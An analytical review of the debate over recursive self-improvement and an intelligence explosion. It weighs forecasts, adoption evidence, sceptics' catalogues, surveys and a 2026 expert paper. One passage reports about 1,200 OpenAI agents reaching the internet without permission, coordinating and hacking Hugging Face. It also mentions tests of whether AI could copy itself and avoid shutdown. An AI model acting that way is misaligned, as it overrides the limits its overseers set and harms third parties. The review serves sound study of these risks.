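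The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Once the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't is included, the experts' chance of AGI is about 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, and it doesn't reach one half until the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because an AI could take over AI research well before it could do every lawyer's and manager's job cheaply, and before most of a panel agreed that it could. But definitions can hardly explain a difference of thirty years, so the panel must also expect research to be harder to automate than the AI Futures Project does, or automated research to achieve less.

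Panels have trouble with wording too. The discussion of *Introducing LEAP* says the institute had to revise an early report after critics found an error in how it had framed one question. The latest forecasts also predate the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's assessment of Anthropic. The panel had already moved in the advocates' direction over the previous nine months, and superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. In the same round, the experts expected the longest tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

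## Whether fast progress in AI would mean fast change in the world

The panel's question about AGI covered what AI will be able to do at a given price, but not how many employers would then use it or what would change if they did. Some sceptics accept that progress in the laboratory is fast and doubt only that the rest of the world will change as quickly.

"AI is coming soon" can refer to capability, adoption or effect. Capability is what AI can do. Adoption is how much people use it, and for what. Effect is what changes as a result, such as the price of legal advice or the number of people who die of cancer. To a lawyer, the claim could mean that a model will soon be able to draft a contract, that rival firms will soon let it, or that clients will soon stop paying for contracts. These could happen decades apart.

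According to Williams, many advocates believe that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. The third prediction doesn't follow from the first two. As he notes, electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues against the third prediction. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think that it will probably transform society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people and institutions will shape how it does so. They count electricity as normal too, so the word doesn't mean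 trivial. They attach no probabilities to their forecast.

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides the route from the laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using the products, and eventually organisations and laws adapt. In slides of the same title, Narayanan takes software as his example. The language model is the method and an AI code editor is the product. Individuals who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters, and extremely personalised software would come with adaptation.

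Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to be slow partly for safety reasons. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply that Scott Alexander helped to write, quotes their evidence at length. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that their developers didn't foresee. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals.

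Some knowledge also comes only from acting in the world. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. This took more than twenty years because each step had to be safe. Testing a drug or an economic policy means experimenting on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies won't and shouldn't let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

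They also regard "superintelligence" as a poor guide to what AI could do to the world. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, which people have gained mostly through technology. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. In forecasting, they think chance limits accuracy and the best human teams are already close to that limit.

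Most of these claims concern only the effects of an explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument holds even if progress in methods is "arbitrarily sped up", so they could accept an explosion inside AI companies and still expect hospitals and courts to change slowly. But two of their claims, if true, would make an explosion itself less likely. The first is that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades, so much more research may bring little progress. The second is that AI needs to learn from the world, which would slow the growth of some capabilities as well as their use.

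### The AI Futures Project's reply

Alexander and his colleagues answer that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, hire experts and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can open ChatGPT. They cite studies in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

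This reply seriously weakens the premise that institutions control adoption, since millions of people have started using chatbots at work without waiting for their employers to decide. It provides much less evidence about effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool is different from using it seriously. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 per cent of doctors said they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. That is far below 76 per cent, so the two surveys must have counted different things or reached different doctors.

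The same dispute surrounds the best-known statistic about AI adoption, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls this historically fast but says that the depth of use "tells a more complex story". Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a year later ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users.

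Another study that they cite makes it possible to separate adoption from effect. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The estimated rise in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which amounts to

rise in productivity = share of hours with AI × gain in those hours

with a gain of 25 per cent. More adoption raises the first factor and more capability raises the second. If people had used the same tools for half of their working hours, productivity would have risen by 12.5 per cent. That would be a very large gain, but it would happen once, and further growth would need better tools.

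The AI Futures Project objects that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. This is fair, because a minister's five-minute conversation with a chatbot could matter more than a thousand hours of routine letters. But the number of users is a poor measure too. METR's trial found that AI slowed programmers down, and the AI Futures Project jokes that if a harmful tool spreads this fast, a useful one will spread even faster. But if people eagerly adopt tools that make them slower, adoption figures are little evidence that AI has the effects its users believe it has.

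A better argument for fast adoption is that future AI could remove the obstacles itself. According to the 2026 review, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested that such systems might learn on the job and adapt to each organisation, as a new employee does. That would remove much of the cost of redesigning work around a new machine, but not legal liability or the need for a regulator's approval. The argument also assumes that AI will be able to learn on the job, which Patel thinks today's models can't do.

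The AI Futures Project's second answer is that most of the economy can adopt AI slowly without affecting its forecast. Its scenario depends mainly on adoption by the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, so their argument does not cover adoption by the armed forces. The AI companies matter most to the scenario, because they could run the self-improvement loop on their own. These companies are lightly regulated, know how to use AI and already use their latest models.

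This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that slow adoption rules out an intelligence explosion. In the productivity formula, one company could raise its own share of hours with AI close to 100 per cent while the national figure barely moved. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that their case didn't depend on slow progress inside the companies. The AI Futures Project needs another step to show that the rest of the world would also change fast. It argues briefly that once the companies have superintelligence, they can use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

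The answer then depends on how persuasive an AI could be, so the argument about the limits of human ability matters here. Alexander and his colleagues see no reason to put the limit at the human level. Forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, first when researchers identified superforecasters and then with better ways of combining their judgements, and someone writing in 1980 might have mistaken the professional pundits of the day for the best forecasters possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability includes the tools people use, so better AI would also make teams of people better forecasters. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that people could already be exactly at the limit in forecasting. Neither side has much evidence about persuasion. Even a regulator persuaded to cut red tape would need time to change the rules.

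Advocates have a better answer to the complaint that superintelligence is incoherent. Alexander and his colleagues cite a spoof paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. "Larger" might refer to height, weight or volume, and a long thin snake is hard to rank, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. Likewise, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but both were cleverer than a tree shrew. This shows that the word "superintelligence" is meaningful, but not how much power such an intelligence would have.

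Advocates argue that learning from the world need not be as slow as it was for self-driving cars, which took twenty years, because teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They say the cars were slow because AI needs far more data than people do, and that this could change. A reader who teaches motorcycling objected that learners steer correctly without any instruction, using a method most of them would find baffling if someone explained it. This suggests that they start with relevant skills. If so, AI may have more to learn than a teenager does. The example of teenage drivers shows that faster learning is possible, but doesn't indicate when AI will manage it.

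Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that automated research would increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees, but points out that a continuous rise can be very steep, like the face of Mount Everest. This is correct, so the prediction of a gradual increase does not distinguish the two views.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that Alexander mostly talks past them in his reply. Self-improvement is the crux for him, whereas they think the main obstacles lie outside AI systems and better system design would not remove them. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. This is a larger concession than it looks, because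 if the obstacles were all external, self-improvement should make little difference to the thesis.

### Common ground

In November 2025, authors from both camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They write that it grew out of a workshop that July, where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

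They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do nearly everything faster and more cheaply. Until then, whenever AI automated one part of a job or of AI research, something else would become the bottleneck. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology, and the normal-technology view would have failed.

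Both camps thought that AI might match or beat experts on every major benchmark by 2027 or 2028, yet might still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen agreed "only barely". These three gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, two to four years later than in April. Both camps wanted companies to be more open about their work, and thought a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

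Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about how far benchmark scores exceed real usefulness, and about where strong AGI would come from. *AI 2027* expects strong AGI to follow once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

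The joint statement in Asterisk contains no agreed list of observations that would separate the two views, and describes such measures as still in development. The one clear test is strong AGI within ten years, which is of little use as a warning because it is the event people want to be warned about. A reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, and the statement doesn't answer this. According to a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said elsewhere that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. That is a better test because it has a date and could be met well before AGI, although people could argue at length about what counts as "fairly general".

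Some of the common ground has not lasted. The statement predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but within a year OpenAI's system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematics may not count as science, and people had chosen the problem, but few readers of the statement would have expected the result. The statement also said that automating parts of AI research would speed it up, though not dramatically. METR has since estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic has about doubled, which Anthropic describes as dramatic in its own policy. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates, but it now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so it can hardly still expect early 2029 to look much like 2025.

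### The positions in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted their position too. In September 2025 they said little about recursive self-improvement except that the field was "nowhere close" to it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announce a research organisation whose first question is how to measure progress towards it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say that they take self-improvement seriously. They still think that the speed of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI does.

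The title refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Defenders of existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously.

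Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. If a new drug takes three years to discover and seven to test, instantaneous discovery by AI would cut the total from ten years to seven, a reduction of only 30 per cent. Sceptics often stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues go on to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators might change their procedures. If such reforms also halved the testing time, the drug would take three and a half years.

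This makes their position more useful, but it also weakens the forecast in the 2025 essay. If institutions can remove the obstacles, the slow pace of earlier technologies is a less reliable guide to the pace of AI, and the reforms that Kapoor and colleagues recommend would make its effects arrive sooner. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* makes the related point that AI may well have gradual effects at first and still not be a normal technology.

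Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is the experiment in which reviewers rejected two papers that AI agents had written. But AI's success on freelance projects, which can't be marked automatically, has risen sharply, so the gap may not be growing everywhere.

In a separate note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does, Narayanan argues that none of these steps implies the next: delegating tasks to AI, automating them, automating the whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, he says, yet they ship products only moderately faster and still need people. He expects the same in research, where people would keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task.

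Narayanan is right that each step needs its own evidence. But METR's assessment suggests the steps needn't come in that order, because it found much faster progress at a company where AI could not yet run the most important parts of training by itself. Unusually for someone who regards AI as a normal technology, Narayanan also thinks that "full" self-improvement, with no people in the loop, could upset the balance of control between people and AI, and that it would be a better target for regulation than superintelligence.

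Smith, who had published Naam's sceptical essays on his blog, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. He has grown "increasingly skeptical" that this is the right discussion to have.

He gets some support from Forethought's conservative scenario, in which a decade of growing AI effort produces at least a century's worth of technological progress without any self-improvement loop. A burst of software progress that slows from its first day could still be enormous. So fast change doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about institutions, an explosion wouldn't guarantee it. Williams similarly says that the sceptics' best arguments dispute how fast and how far AI will change things, but not the direction.

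Whether there is an intelligence explosion would affect how much warning people get. If AI improved over twenty years, its effects would appear in hospitals, offices and courts while there was still time to change the rules. If most of the improvement happened inside one company in a year, adoption figures would show almost no change until it was over.

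## How the debate has been judged

Much of the argument over an intelligence explosion is about the people taking part. Sceptics accuse advocates of hype, having money at stake, and something close to religious belief, while advocates accuse sceptics of denial, wishful thinking, or never having read the literature.

### Arguments from motive

Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, gives a mild version of the sceptics' charge. He accepts that thousands of AI agents now do useful work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but he thinks the frantic culture around these companies amplifies every worry about AI, and that "fear sells". The step from there to human extinction "feels very religious" to him. He also recalls that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not appear when predicted. Anyone can check that last point. His other criticisms offer reasons why people might believe in a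 danger, but they do not show whether it is real.

An example in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) shows the difficulty. Robbins likens the AI warnings to a sermon of 1014 in which the Archbishop of York told the English that the world was nearing its end. The archbishop was wrong about that, but as Robbins tells the story, a Viking army had by then landed in Kent and burned Oxford, and the king had fled to Normandy. Anyone who ignored the archbishop because he sounded like a preacher would have missed the danger from the Vikings.

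The quarrel became personal in autumn 2026, when Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Much of their exchange was about who had insulted whom. Pinker declined the debate and denied making personal attacks, saying he had mostly offered reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but called Pinker's writing about AI "dishonorable". Pinker replied again in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), an essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

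Motives matter when people have to take someone's word, as they do with Anthropic's unpublished data. Salvaggio describes METR, which assessed that data, as having close ties to the industry it monitors, and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Bayes' theorem shows how much this should count. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Anthropic's research has sped up a great deal and that it hasn't. An impartial observer would report a large speed-up nine times in ten if there were one, and one time in ten if there weren't. Such a report raises the probability of a large speed-up from 50 to 90 per cent. But if a company keen to impress investors would get a favourable report published six times in ten even without a large speed-up, the same report raises the probability only to 60 per cent.

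If the company would make the same claim whether or not it were true, the probability stays at 50%. It would fall below 50% only if the company were more likely to make the claim when it was false.

An author's motive hardly matters when every step of the argument is public. Readers can confirm that progress speeds up in the growth equation if *r* is above one, whether or not the author owns shares in an AI company. They have to rely on trust only for inputs they can't check, such as a company's private estimate of *r*.

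AI companies have also been accused of both playing AI down and talking it up for money. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compares them to tobacco firms that denied the dangers of smoking, arguing that AI companies' profits depend on developing AI without restrictions. Salvaggio suspects the industry of exaggerating, and calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. Both motives are plausible, so a company's financial interest isn't enough to show which of the two it is doing.

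### The catalogues of objections

Yampolskiy's comparison comes from *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the first of two attempts to list everything that sceptics say. It sorts 35 objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Most dispute whether AI is dangerous, but several concern how soon advanced AI will arrive or whether it can improve itself.

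Most of the replies are a few lines long. Some sceptics say that self-improvement is impossible because of the limits of computation and the complexity of software. Yampolskiy answers in a single sentence that such limits are no problem as long as they lie above the human level. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks that improvement has a limit, but it doesn't answer the economists, who say that each further step takes more work.

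When sceptics say that superintelligence is centuries away, Yampolskiy replies that making it safe may take even longer, and that it might come sooner than they think. He later calls the actual time to human-level AI "irrelevant", because he expects safe AI always to take longer. This is a case for starting safety research early, but he weighs no evidence about dates, so a sceptic about timelines could accept it without changing any forecast. He also argues that even a tiny probability of superintelligence outweighs the sceptics' doubts once it is multiplied by the infinite value of the universe. But any probability above zero gives the same infinite result, so the argument is equally strong however weak the evidence is.

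Before he answers the objections, Yampolskiy explains why people make them. He says that psychologists and web developers aren't experts, and that AI researchers are the wrong experts, because building AI is different from making it safe. Other sceptics, he says, don't know the literature or have met only weak versions of the arguments. Some people do fit these descriptions, but together the descriptions leave AI safety researchers as almost the only qualified judges, and someone who thinks the risk is small has little reason to enter that field. Yampolskiy also finds it hard to see how "a sharp mind" could study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced, but Thorstad has studied the case for an intelligence explosion more closely than most of its supporters and isn't persuaded by it.

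The comparison with science denial is the least fair part. Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, a definition he adapts from the climate debate. Yet he says that most mainstream AI researchers are sceptical, and when sceptics appeal to that majority, he replies that facts aren't subject to a vote. He can't rely on a consensus and also dismiss majority opinion. He accepts that "skepticism" is the better word for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist. He also admits he would benefit if his field prospered.

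Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title, concede more. They write that climate scientists can measure and predict with more confidence than anyone can about AI, including AI timelines. Doubting a measured rise in temperature is very different from doubting that METR's time horizons will keep doubling until 2028.

In the 2023 survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote far more sceptics and answer them at greater length, but they sort the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". They put doubts about timelines under the heading "Crux of Time Illusion", classing them as errors before examining them. Their main reply is again to urge caution, and they compare waiting to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. They warn sceptics against predicting AI's future from the past, but then do so themselves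 by arguing that many things AI does today once seemed impossible. One critic had said that AI which improves mainly by adding data doesn't look like a recipe for recursive self-improvement. They answer that "new possibilities could immediately create a self-improving system", which is true but could have been said in any year since Good's paper.

The science writer Michael Shermer objected that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of conditions, any one of which might fail. The survey replies that AI already does harm today, which doesn't address whether those conditions would all hold. Luuk, although a critic of fast takeoff, gives advocates a better answer. He breaks a rapid AI catastrophe into six conditions and finds three routes through them, so blocking one route may leave the others open. He concludes that disagreements about fast takeoff are really about which condition is implausible.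 Neither catalogue examines which condition its sceptics doubt.

### A survey of what experts have read

Yampolskiy's claim that sceptics don't know the literature can be tested. The surveys of dates had asked experts when they expected advanced AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the reasons behind experts' views, using statements drawn partly from Yampolskiy's list. About 10 per cent of the 1,090 people who received the survey by email replied. The 111 respondents were mostly academics, and most of the people Field contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

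Field found that 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 42 per cent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Many did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63 per cent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to think that others exaggerate the risks. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

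The correlation in Field's survey was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. With 111 respondents, the true figure could plausibly be between −0.05 and −0.40. The correlation also doesn't show whether reading about AI's dangers came before worrying about them, since people who already worry are more likely to read about them. AI safety researchers, who made up 9 per cent of the sample, know these terms because of their work, and many took up the work because they were worried. Most of these researchers came from the fellowship through which Field ran the survey.

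Field also ran a better test of whether reading changes minds. He randomly assigned each person a short text by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Any changes in opinion were too small to distinguish from chance. The test was limited, because people read for only a few minutes and 24 dropped out before the final part. But it was the only part of the study that could have shown that ignorance causes scepticism, and it found no clear evidence of this.

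A sceptic could use the finding against the most worried respondents, because they knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. And instrumental convergence is about how an advanced AI would behave, so someone could understand it perfectly and still not expect AGI until 2100.

### Looking for the source of the disagreement

Yampolskiy ended his catalogue with a more promising idea, that impartial scientists from outside the field might act as a jury on particular claims. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar in April and May 2023, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 experts in the field who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters.

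Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the worried participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. These are the median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
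|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| A very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The worried group moved by five percentage points, but many participants said that the discussions hadn't caused their change of mind. This is a poor result even for adversarial collaboration, which seldom converts anyone. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported a change in belief, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

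The third row is the most useful for the debate about timelines. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking this century, but their forecasts of when it would take charge of the future were four hundred years apart. So most of their disagreement was about what follows once AI is very capable. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the thousand-year question because it shows that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. That concession is smaller than it sounds, because 30 per cent spread evenly over a thousand years is about 3 per cent a century, and the question also covered outcomes less extreme than extinction.

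The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer could be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and wanted to see demonstrations of danger, whereas the worried group gave theory more weight. In 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents got onto the internet without permission, coordinated with each other and hacked the company Hugging Face. This falls short of the test, but it is the kind of demonstration the sceptics wanted, and it would be worth asking both groups the same questions again.

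The project is limited evidence about an intelligence explosion. It had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed, and its subject was catastrophe, which could happen without such an explosion.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, who had since moved to Google DeepMind, together with Daniel Kokotajlo. Patel had expected a debate, but he reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) that they agreed on far more than he had thought. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel puts Erdil's estimate at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo's above 50, though in the conversation Erdil said "maybe" 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years.

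Erdil traced his disagreement with Kokotajlo to how likely each thought an explosion from software alone was. Erdil didn't think the evidence justified much confidence that AI research would keep accelerating itself for long with a fixed stock of chips. He and Matthew Barnett had made the same objection at Epoch AI. Kokotajlo thought AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

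Erdil's 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, and Kokotajlo's 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1. To reach even odds, Erdil would need evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. In the 2023 project, the final odds of the sceptics and the worried group were about 200-fold apart, though on a different question. Erdil and Kokotajlo said that their difference wasn't huge, and that either figure was high enough to need a serious plan.

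Their forecasts beyond 2029 differ more. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He apparently thinks AI will either take off soon through an intelligence explosion, which he considers unlikely, or take much longer. For 2027 he predicted AI that could beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence that year. Anyone will be able to check these predictions by the end of 2027, though Kokotajlo's stated probability allows a substantial chance that his won't come true.

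### Verdicts from outside

The philosopher Dan Williams leans towards what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics don't call today's models fancy autocomplete, confidently predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall, or assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could copy. Williams counts Pinker and Narayanan among them. He also rejects the idea that advocates of short timelines are charlatans, because many well-informed people outside the AI companies share their view.

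Williams thinks none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, so sceptics must allow that the advocates might be right. He wants that possibility to weigh heavily in collective decisions. This is sensible advice, but the advocates have no decisive argument either, so it doesn't help establish which side is more likely to be right. His point that the advocates are right about the direction of AI matters less to a debate about timelines than he suggests, since Simon was also right about the direction of computer chess but his forecast was thirty years too early.

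The journalists Timothy Lee and Derek Thompson wrote a guide for readers who might have to argue about AI at Thanksgiving dinner. It gives a case for and against on five questions, including whether recursive self-improvement is coming in 2027. Lee and Thompson begin the case for it by admitting that outsiders don't know what the best models can do, because the companies keep them for internal use. They then list conditions that would have to hold. AI must get faster and better at writing code every few months and move on to open-ended tasks. Engineers must be able to hand over more of their work without losing quality, and both researchers at the leading companies and outside evaluators must judge AI's work better than that of the best human coders.

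These conditions are useful because readers can check them against the evidence. The condition about coding looks well supported. The one about open-ended tasks looks half met, since AI agents now do well on many freelance projects but reviewers rejected their research papers. Anthropic's engineers clearly hand more work to AI, but counts of merged code are weak evidence of quality. METR found in November that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Even if all the conditions held, an explosion wouldn't necessarily follow. The conditions don't cover how quickly ideas get harder to find or how far labour can replace compute, and most of the economists' doubts are about those two things.

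### The September 2026 paper

The September 2026 warning from Hinton, Bengio and company scientists does discuss those doubts. It is a 22-author paper led by researchers at GovAI and the University of Cambridge. The authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, though Stan notes that they wrote in a personal capacity. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the main analyses supporting the intelligence explosion hypothesis, are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their work.

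It names four things that could prevent an explosion: diminishing returns, a shortage of compute, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. It also lists a possible shortage of data. The authors are frank about how little they know. They call the evidence on compute mixed, and accept that an explosion from software alone looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They say they have no direct evidence on slow processes and no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Both of Yampolskiy's catalogues are much less fair to the sceptics.

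The paper is weakest on diminishing returns. Its main text cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, between 1.2 and 1.9, and says they suggest radical acceleration once AI does all the research. The 90 per cent intervals appear only in a note, and two of the three extend below one, to 0.73 and 0.38. A bigger problem is that the paper is about an explosion with compute held roughly constant, and Ho and Whitfill's own adjustment for fixed compute would cut these estimates to about a third of their size, roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

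The supplementary notes say that *r* would be lower with fixed compute, but they omit that the paper's own source had made this adjustment and got a value on the other side of the dividing line. Advocates can dispute the adjustment, but the paper should have mentioned it.

The authors also calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They start with software that doubles in efficiency in 4.5 months and make each later doubling take 76 per cent as long as the one before, so nine doublings take 17 months. This comes from setting *a* at 1.40 and *b* at 1.01 in the growth equation. But an *a* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though they warn that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Halving both exponents would leave *r* unchanged, but the tenfold acceleration would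 then take about 32 months. On the other hand, the calculation begins at today's pace, so it leaves out the jump in speed that might come when millions of automated researchers first join a few thousand people.

The paper hardly discusses research taste. It says that AI research has many clear measures of success, and that models sometimes predict better than experts which ideas will work. It mentions an AI-written paper that passed review at a conference workshop, and notes that workshops can have laxer standards. It doesn't mention the two AI-written papers that reviewers had rejected that summer, or the August test in which the best model judged research proposals worse than people do. It gives more room to the sceptics' point about effects, accepting that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

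The paper concludes that there is "a coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion that fits the existing evidence. The claim is modest, and the paper supports it. But the evidence also fits a burst of progress that fades, so the case for urgent action depends mostly on what is at stake. Some of the coverage was less cautious. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) wrote that self-improving AI "will" create an intelligence explosion, while the paper says that it could. The article later reports that the authors consider it far from certain.

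The paper proposes that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for automated researchers, and how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient. Economists on both sides have had to guess at these figures. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that could publish them.
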